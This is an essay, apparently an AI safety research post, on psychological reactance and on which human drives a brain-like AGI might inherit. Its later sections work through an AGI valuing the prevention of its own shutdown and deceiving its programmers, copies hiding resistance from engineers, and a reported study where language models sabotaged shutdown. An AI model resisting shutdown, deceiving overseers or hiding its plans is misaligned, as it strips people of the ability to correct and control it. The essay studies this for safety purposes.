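*Reactance revisited* (Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm, 2021) compared a COVID-19 vaccine mandate with a vaccine shortage in experiments with 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans. Both provoked reactance, but mostly in different people. Among the Americans, with each extra point of willingness to get vaccinated (on a seven-point scale), reactance to the shortage rose by 0.57 points and reactance to the mandate fell by 0.72 points, compared with reactance to a free choice. People evidently reacted to losing the option they wanted, whether they lost it to a mandate or a shortage.

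Reactance was slightly more strongly linked to protest under the mandate than under the shortage. Each extra point of reactance was associated with a 0.79-point increase in willingness to take action such as signing a petition under the mandate, compared with 0.68 under the shortage. A bargaining theory would predict this difference, but a petition is also more likely to end a mandate than a shortage.

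The comparison is not quite between an impersonal restriction and one imposed by people. The mandate and the shortage removed different options, and in the shortage scenario somebody had decided who would get the vaccine first. All the participants were also imagining the situation rather than experiencing it.

Economic games provide better evidence that people object specifically to control by other people. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) reports that Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2004 that people demanded better odds before trusting a person with a decision than before leaving it to a randomising device. Butler and Miller later found a smaller difference when the person deciding couldn't foresee the consequences. So people apparently objected to someone knowingly deciding against them, not just to a human making the decision. But they may have feared betrayal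 more than a loss of freedom.

Neri and Rommeswinkel had people bid in an auction for the right to make a decision that affected two players. They varied how far this right let a player determine her own outcome, determine the other player's, or stop the other player from determining hers. On average, participants valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis. However, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce interference when doing so had no practical benefit.

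The experiment with two equally good lotteries may offer a compromise. Roughly half of what people paid to choose for themselves seems to have been to keep a stranger from choosing. They paid the rest even when the alternative was a coin toss, so that part can't have been a reaction to another person's will.

Evidence from machines is mixed. In *When artificial social agents try to persuade people*, Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2011) found that people showed more reactance to advice accompanied by a picture or film of a robot than to advice given only as text. This suggests that people react more to something that seems like a person. But in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found that people intended to resist surveillance by an algorithm more than surveillance by a human. Although the algorithm had no wish to dominate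 anyone, people may have resented whoever decided to use it, or felt that they couldn't explain themselves to it.

A fair test would compare a road closed by a storm with one closed by a mayor, and make the two closures alike in other ways. Storm damage is usually final, while a mayor may change his mind, and people tend to rationalise restrictions they consider certain. A mayor who closes a road may also close the park next, so people should react more strongly to him even if they are motivated only to protect their options. Experimenters would need to match the chances that the road reopens and that other closures follow. They would also need to measure how much people want to go to the beach, because people who can't blame a storm may still want to go.

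### Reactance as a by-product

Reactance could be a by-product of other traits. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and biologists don't think the colour evolved to serve a purpose. Similarly, general anger at being blocked, planning and learned norms might together produce everything we call reactance.

This account can explain the mixed results. A storm blocks people's goals, so it should provoke some frustration. A mayor who blocks the same goals may also break a norm and show that he is likely to cause more trouble, so he should provoke more frustration. The standard measures of reactance can't rule this account out, because they hardly distinguish reactance from ordinary annoyance.

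This explanation accounts less well for people who give something up for a choice that brings them nothing. No one had blocked their goals, and planning would have led them to refuse the trade. They may have been acting out of habit. People also seem to learn more from the good results of free choices than from the bad ones, which could make choosing look better than it is. But that bias might itself be innate, in which case evolution would have produced part of the preference for choice without a separate drive.

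In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for readily inventing a purpose for a trait, then inventing another if the first turned out to be wrong. The theories about autonomy are open to this criticism because they can explain both defiance of a leader, as a way our ancestors resisted bullies, and obedience, as a way they avoided beatings. The by-product account has the same weakness, since a lifetime of habit can explain almost any preference for choice in an adult.

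Researchers could make all these theories easier to refute by testing them on the same people. If reactance is bargaining, it should be stronger in people with more power to hurt whoever restricts them, and weaker when the loss is an accident. If it protects options, it should depend on how many options remain, and a person's bargaining power should make little difference. If neither bargaining power nor the number of remaining options mattered after researchers controlled for how much people wanted the lost option and whether they thought they were entitled to it, a special motive would have little left to explain.

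## What an AGI built on copied human motivational circuitry would inherit

If reactance is a by-product of anger, planning and learned norms, a brain-like AGI could inherit some of these without the others. Steven Byrnes's theory of the brain helps estimate which, because it separates what people learn from what makes them want anything in the first place.

### Learned ideas and innate rewards

According to Byrnes, the cortex gradually builds a model of the world by predicting sensory input, while other parts of the learning subsystem learn which thoughts and actions bring reward from the steering subsystem. For example, the steering subsystem makes eating pleasant when the body is short of food, so a girl may learn to look forward to visiting a particular bakery.

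Byrnes (2026) argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from such innate rewards. He gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning and reward. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. By the same argument, it would never start fighting for its freedom.

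Some evidence for this division comes from the types of cells in each part of the brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points out that a mouse's cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but its hypothalamus and brainstem contain the most types of neuron. The paper suggests that a general learning system can repeat a few standard parts, while each innate reaction needs its own parts. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem can cause thirst, itching or nausea.

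The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Byrnes inspired its main idea, so it isn't independent support for his theory. A varied brainstem also doesn't show that the cortex lacks innate knowledge. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would probably reject this part of his theory. If they are right, engineers who copied only the cortex might copy some innate social reactions with it.

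If Byrnes is right, genes would have trouble specifying a drive for autonomy. A mouse runs from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, as a diving hawk does. Its genes attach this reaction to a simple detector in the brainstem rather than to the idea of a hawk, because they can't determine in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent hawks. Byrnes argues on similar grounds that social status is too abstract to be an innate goal. He thinks people come to want it through simpler reactions, such as pleasure when someone they admire seems to like them.

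Autonomy is at least as abstract as status, so a dedicated drive for it would need a simpler trigger, such as an action that stops having its usual effect, pressure on the arms or an angry face. The first trigger would explain why babies got upset when pulling their string no longer worked. But that trigger would respond to a broken string as readily as to an order.

### Two ways to build a brain-like AGI

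*Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety 12: Two Paths Forward* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two ways to give such a machine acceptable motives. On the *controlled* route, designers choose a goal, such as a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to make the machine want it. On the *social-instinct* route, they figure out how human social instincts work, change the ones they dislike and install the rest. Designers could combine the two routes, but nobody yet knows how to do either.

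Byrnes also separates the drives that general intelligence needs from other human drives. The first group may include curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. The second includes hunger, love, guilt and the sense of fairness. He concludes that intelligence doesn't depend on the usual social instincts, because some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack several of them. A brain-like AGI would have the second group of drives only if its designers understood them and chose to include them.

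Even a necessary drive may be needed only at first. An inexperienced AGI might require innate curiosity to learn anything, but a knowledgeable one would look for information because it had found information useful. An AGI could also come to like control because it had found control useful. Byrnes's examples of necessary drives don't include White's effectance, the proposed motive to affect one's surroundings, but it would be a reasonable addition, since a young learner has to find out what its actions do.

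Neither Byrnes nor Chen and Macosko include autonomy or reactance in their examples of innate drives. Chen and Macosko mention pain, loneliness, embarrassment, compassion and curiosity. Jaak Panksepp's list of basic emotional systems in mammals includes rage but not autonomy. Byrnes comes closest when he mentions "teenage rebellion", alongside rage and lust for power, as something designers would probably want to leave out.

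Deci and Ryan consider the need for autonomy innate, and Leotti and colleagues say the same of the desire for control. But the brain regions Leotti and colleagues point to, the prefrontal cortex and striatum, belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem. Since no one has identified a circuit for autonomy in the steering subsystem, any estimate of what a machine would inherit is an inference from studies of humans and animals.

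### Which responses would carry over

The table gives rough estimates for three possible machines, all of which learn and plan as the human brain does. The first has goals that its designers chose. The second has human social instincts without rage, rebellion or lust for power. The third has a complete copy of human drives.

| Response | Designed goals | Edited instincts | Complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
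| Keeping useful options | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Overvaluing free choices | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Anger at blocked actions | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Resistance to being dominated | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Minding the loss of choices it considers its own | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

Any capable planner has a reason to keep useful options open, as the theorem about doors and places suggests, whether or not engineers have copied anything from humans. Byrnes traces this to preferences about the distant future, because spare money or access to a laboratory takes time to become useful. He doesn't think that every possible AGI would have such preferences, but he expects one without them to achieve little.

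This kind of planning can look like a wish for freedom. Suppose an AGI values finishing its solar cell at 100 units and expects a 20% chance that its programmers will shut it down first. Preventing the shutdown is worth

0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

An AGI that cared only about the solar cell would prevent the shutdown whenever the downside of doing so was less than 20 units. If it could do so only by deceiving its programmers, and it disliked deceiving them by 50 units, it would accept the risk. But if the solar cell were worth 1,000 units, preventing the shutdown would be worth 200, and the AGI would deceive them unless it treated honesty as a rule rather than something to weigh against the solar cell.

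This AGI would have no reason to be angry, unlike a teenager who slams a door. Byrnes compares it to someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed and packs a lunch. It might also hide its plans, so its programmers could see less resistance from it than from an angry machine that was much less dangerous.

**Overvaluing free choices.** If the brain's learning rule makes people learn more from the good results of free choices than from the bad ones, a machine that copied the rule exactly would inherit this bias. But engineers would probably remove a bias that wasted reward, unless it helped with learning.

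The effect might also be mild. In the experiment with pictures of euro signs, a moderately better alternative cancelled people's average preference for the free option. An AGI with the same bias might insist on making a decision itself when someone else could make it slightly better, but it wouldn't necessarily resent being overruled.

**Anger at blocked actions.** Whether an AGI would get angry when blocked depends on whether engineers copy the circuits for anger. Byrnes notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and he expects the same to be true of humans. The studies of infants suggest that people need little learning to get angry at losing something they controlled. An AGI with a complete copy of the circuitry would therefore probably react the same way, and a broken network connection might annoy it as much as a refused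 request.

It might also be angry more often than a person. Byrnes considers it possible that a brain-like AGI would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain, though he says the real figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, waiting a minute for approval would be like waiting

1,000 / 60 ≈ 17 hours.

Human anger evolved among people who answered each other at roughly the same speed. An AGI with unmodified human anger might find the delays of ordinary supervision unbearable, even if it had no objection to being supervised. Chen and Macosko describe a similar mismatch in caribou, which still time their migration by day length, although a warmer climate now makes the plants they eat grow earlier.

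Designers could avoid this by leaving anger out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, argues that a machine won't resent losing something it feels entitled to unless its programmers build in that response. This is persuasive for a machine with designed goals, but less so for one with copied drives, because programmers could build in the resentment without realising it. Even a machine without anger might learn to act angry if threats got results.

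**Resistance to being dominated.** A machine might inherit only some of the tendencies in Boehm's theory. For instance, if its designers removed the resentment of being dominated but kept the tendency to submit, it might obey whoever seemed most powerful.

Byrnes thinks designers could separate some social instincts. He believes compassion and the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes depend on different circuits, so designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second. But he warns of side effects and says some good and bad instincts may be inseparable. In an earlier version of his series, he suggested that jealousy and the sense of fairness might have a common origin. If resentment of bullies also makes people stand up for others, removing it to make an AGI easy to supervise could make it just as easy for a tyrant to use.

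The remaining instincts could still cause disobedience. Byrnes thinks people tend to imitate those they admire and sometimes deliberately act unlike those they dislike. An AGI with these tendencies might do the opposite of what a disliked supervisor wanted, even if it didn't care about its own freedom. He suggests that designers might be able to choose whom it admires, which parents can't do with a teenager.

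We also don't know what would make a machine feel dominated. A typed order might be enough if the human reaction begins with the thought that somebody wants to control one's life, but it may not be if the reaction begins with a raised voice or a threatening face.

An AGI with human social instincts might take pride in making its own decisions and feel insulted when someone took away a choice it considered its own. An AGI with designed goals could also learn which decisions its programmers had left to it, but it would mind losing one only if the loss interfered with its goals.

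In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. A child may become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children admire that knowledge, or because she loves the films herself. An AGI could likewise learn to value independence from people it admired, or because it already enjoyed acting without interference. Only the second would require a separate liking for choice or control.

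People may encourage this. Byrnes observes that some people already like the idea of giving AGIs rights, independence and assertiveness, and he expects the idea to spread. An AGI that hears from thousands of users that it deserves to make its own decisions would learn that entitlement much as a child does.

Careful teaching may not prevent it, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its training. Byrnes compares such an AGI to a young person who moves to a distant city and gradually drops habits her parents taught her. He therefore expects early training to matter less in the long run than the AGI's innate rewards and its experiences in the real world. But he notes that an AGI might take irreversible actions early on, or alter its own code to make its first desires permanent.

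### An AGI that has never been free

Suppose engineers build an AGI to design solar cells and give it a complete copy of human drives. From the start, they have let it read only books they approve, and it has never used the internet. After a year, it reads a biography and learns that human engineers look up whatever they like.

Reactance theory predicts little reaction during that year, because the AGI doesn't believe it is free to use the internet. It has learned from the biography that people have this freedom, but not that it does too. Similarly, a ten-year-old knows that adults can drive, but she doesn't usually feel that she has lost that freedom herself. The AGI should react only if it concludes that it has the same right as the engineers.

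It may not take much for an AGI to come to expect a freedom. The students in the record experiment expected a choice because an experimenter had promised them one. Reactance theory therefore implies that engineers would provoke the AGI most by giving it internet access and then taking that access away. But Iranians reacted more strongly than Canadians to government censorship, which suggests that long restriction doesn't always make people expect less freedom.

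If the AGI has the human need for autonomy, self-determination theory predicts that it could be frustrated from its first day, before it had heard of the internet. But the theory doesn't predict frustration from every restriction. If the engineers explained why they limited its reading and the AGI agreed, it would be acting willingly. The biography would matter mainly if it made the engineers' reasons less convincing.

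It is doubtful that this theory applies to a machine, because it doesn't specify the mechanism that makes people do badly without autonomy. If people suffer because they must work against their other desires, an AGI whose only desire was to design solar cells would have no conflicting desires to make it suffer while designing them. If the harm comes from a specific human reaction, an AGI would experience it only if engineers copied that reaction.

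If resistance comes only from planning, the AGI should resist as soon as it notices that the approved books lack something it needs. The biography could increase its resistance by revealing that the internet contains useful measurements of materials. Learning that human engineers also choose their own clothes should have no effect, since choosing clothes wouldn't help it design a solar cell.

Engineers could compare these predictions more directly than psychologists can, because they could start with identical copies of the AGI. They could give half the copies internet access and later take it away, while the other half never had it. Within each half, they could tell some copies, truthfully, that the internet would help with their work and tell the rest that it would not.

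If reactance theory is right, the copies that lost access should try hardest to get it, even if it is useless to them. If planning explains everything, how hard they try should depend only on how useful access is. Self-determination theory predicts that copies in any of the four groups will do worse if they don't accept the restriction.

Engineers could also run the test that researchers can't run on children. They could raise one copy in an environment where its choices never mattered, then offer it a choice that brought no benefit. If the copy kept choosing long after the novelty had worn off, that would be much better evidence for a dedicated drive than anything psychologists have found in adults.

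A copy that understood these experiments might hide its resistance if it expected the engineers to alter any copy that misbehaved. If brain-like AGIs are conscious, as Byrnes expects, an experiment meant to frustrate some of them might make them suffer.

### Why a copy might not behave like a person

Even the third machine in the table is unlikely to be a perfect copy. Byrnes doubts that researchers will reproduce all the circuits behind human social behaviour, and says a more realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of circuits that produce 80% of the behaviour. Designers therefore couldn't assume that every finding about people would apply to the machine.

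The missing parts could make it milder or worse than a person. A machine with human anger but without the human tendency to rationalise permanent restrictions could resent a rule long after most people would have accepted it. Competition between companies might also affect which parts designers keep. Byrnes expects that if there are many AGIs, companies will face pressure to replace generous ones with selfish ones.

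A machine would not go through puberty unless its designers simulated it. Chen and Macosko cite puberty and dominance among the factors that can change the strength of innate drives, and designers could leave these changes out. This might prevent some teenage rebellion, but probably not much, because age made little difference to trait reactance among the pupils in Hunan and adolescents seem to learn which decisions to claim partly from their peers.

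An AGI's lack of a body may matter less than it seems to. No one can hold down the arms of a program in a data centre, but its actions can still fail or be blocked. Byrnes points to the writer Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet. Byrnes adds that engineers could simulate a body, or hormones, if intelligence turned out to need them.

An AGI might also have a very strange childhood. Running a thousand times as fast as a brain, it could gain about 20 years of experience in a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, that alone would take

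5,000 / (24 × 7) ≈ 30 weeks,

unless several copies held conversations at once and pooled what they learned. Byrnes suggests that it might learn about people mainly by watching videos instead. It would then see thousands of children argue with their parents, but it would never find out by arguing which decisions its own supervisors would let it make. Its peers might be other copies of itself, so if engineers gave one copy more freedom, the rest might start to expect the same.

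People differ so much on the Hong questionnaire that knowing a machine's motivational circuitry was copied from humans wouldn't tell us how reactant it would be. Designers would presumably prefer to copy someone with a very low score, but nobody knows which circuits make such a person different or how much of the difference comes from upbringing.

### Language models

Large language models are a poor guide to what a brain-like AGI would inherit, because they get human behaviour from text and not from copied circuits. Chen and Macosko compare them to the learning subsystem, and Byrnes argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. Developers also train them with rewards, so the contrast isn't complete. But a model can write like a rebellious teenager without having anything like a teenager's anger, just because its training text contains many rebellious teenagers. In 2025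 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave several models simple tasks and warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown to finish their tasks, even when instructed not to interfere, in some cases in as many as 97% of runs. The wording of the instructions affected how often they did it. They may have been imitating human self-preservation, or finishing tasks because training had rewarded it. To test for anything like reactance, researchers would have to check whether the models resisted a shutdown ordered by a person more than an equally avoidable power cut.
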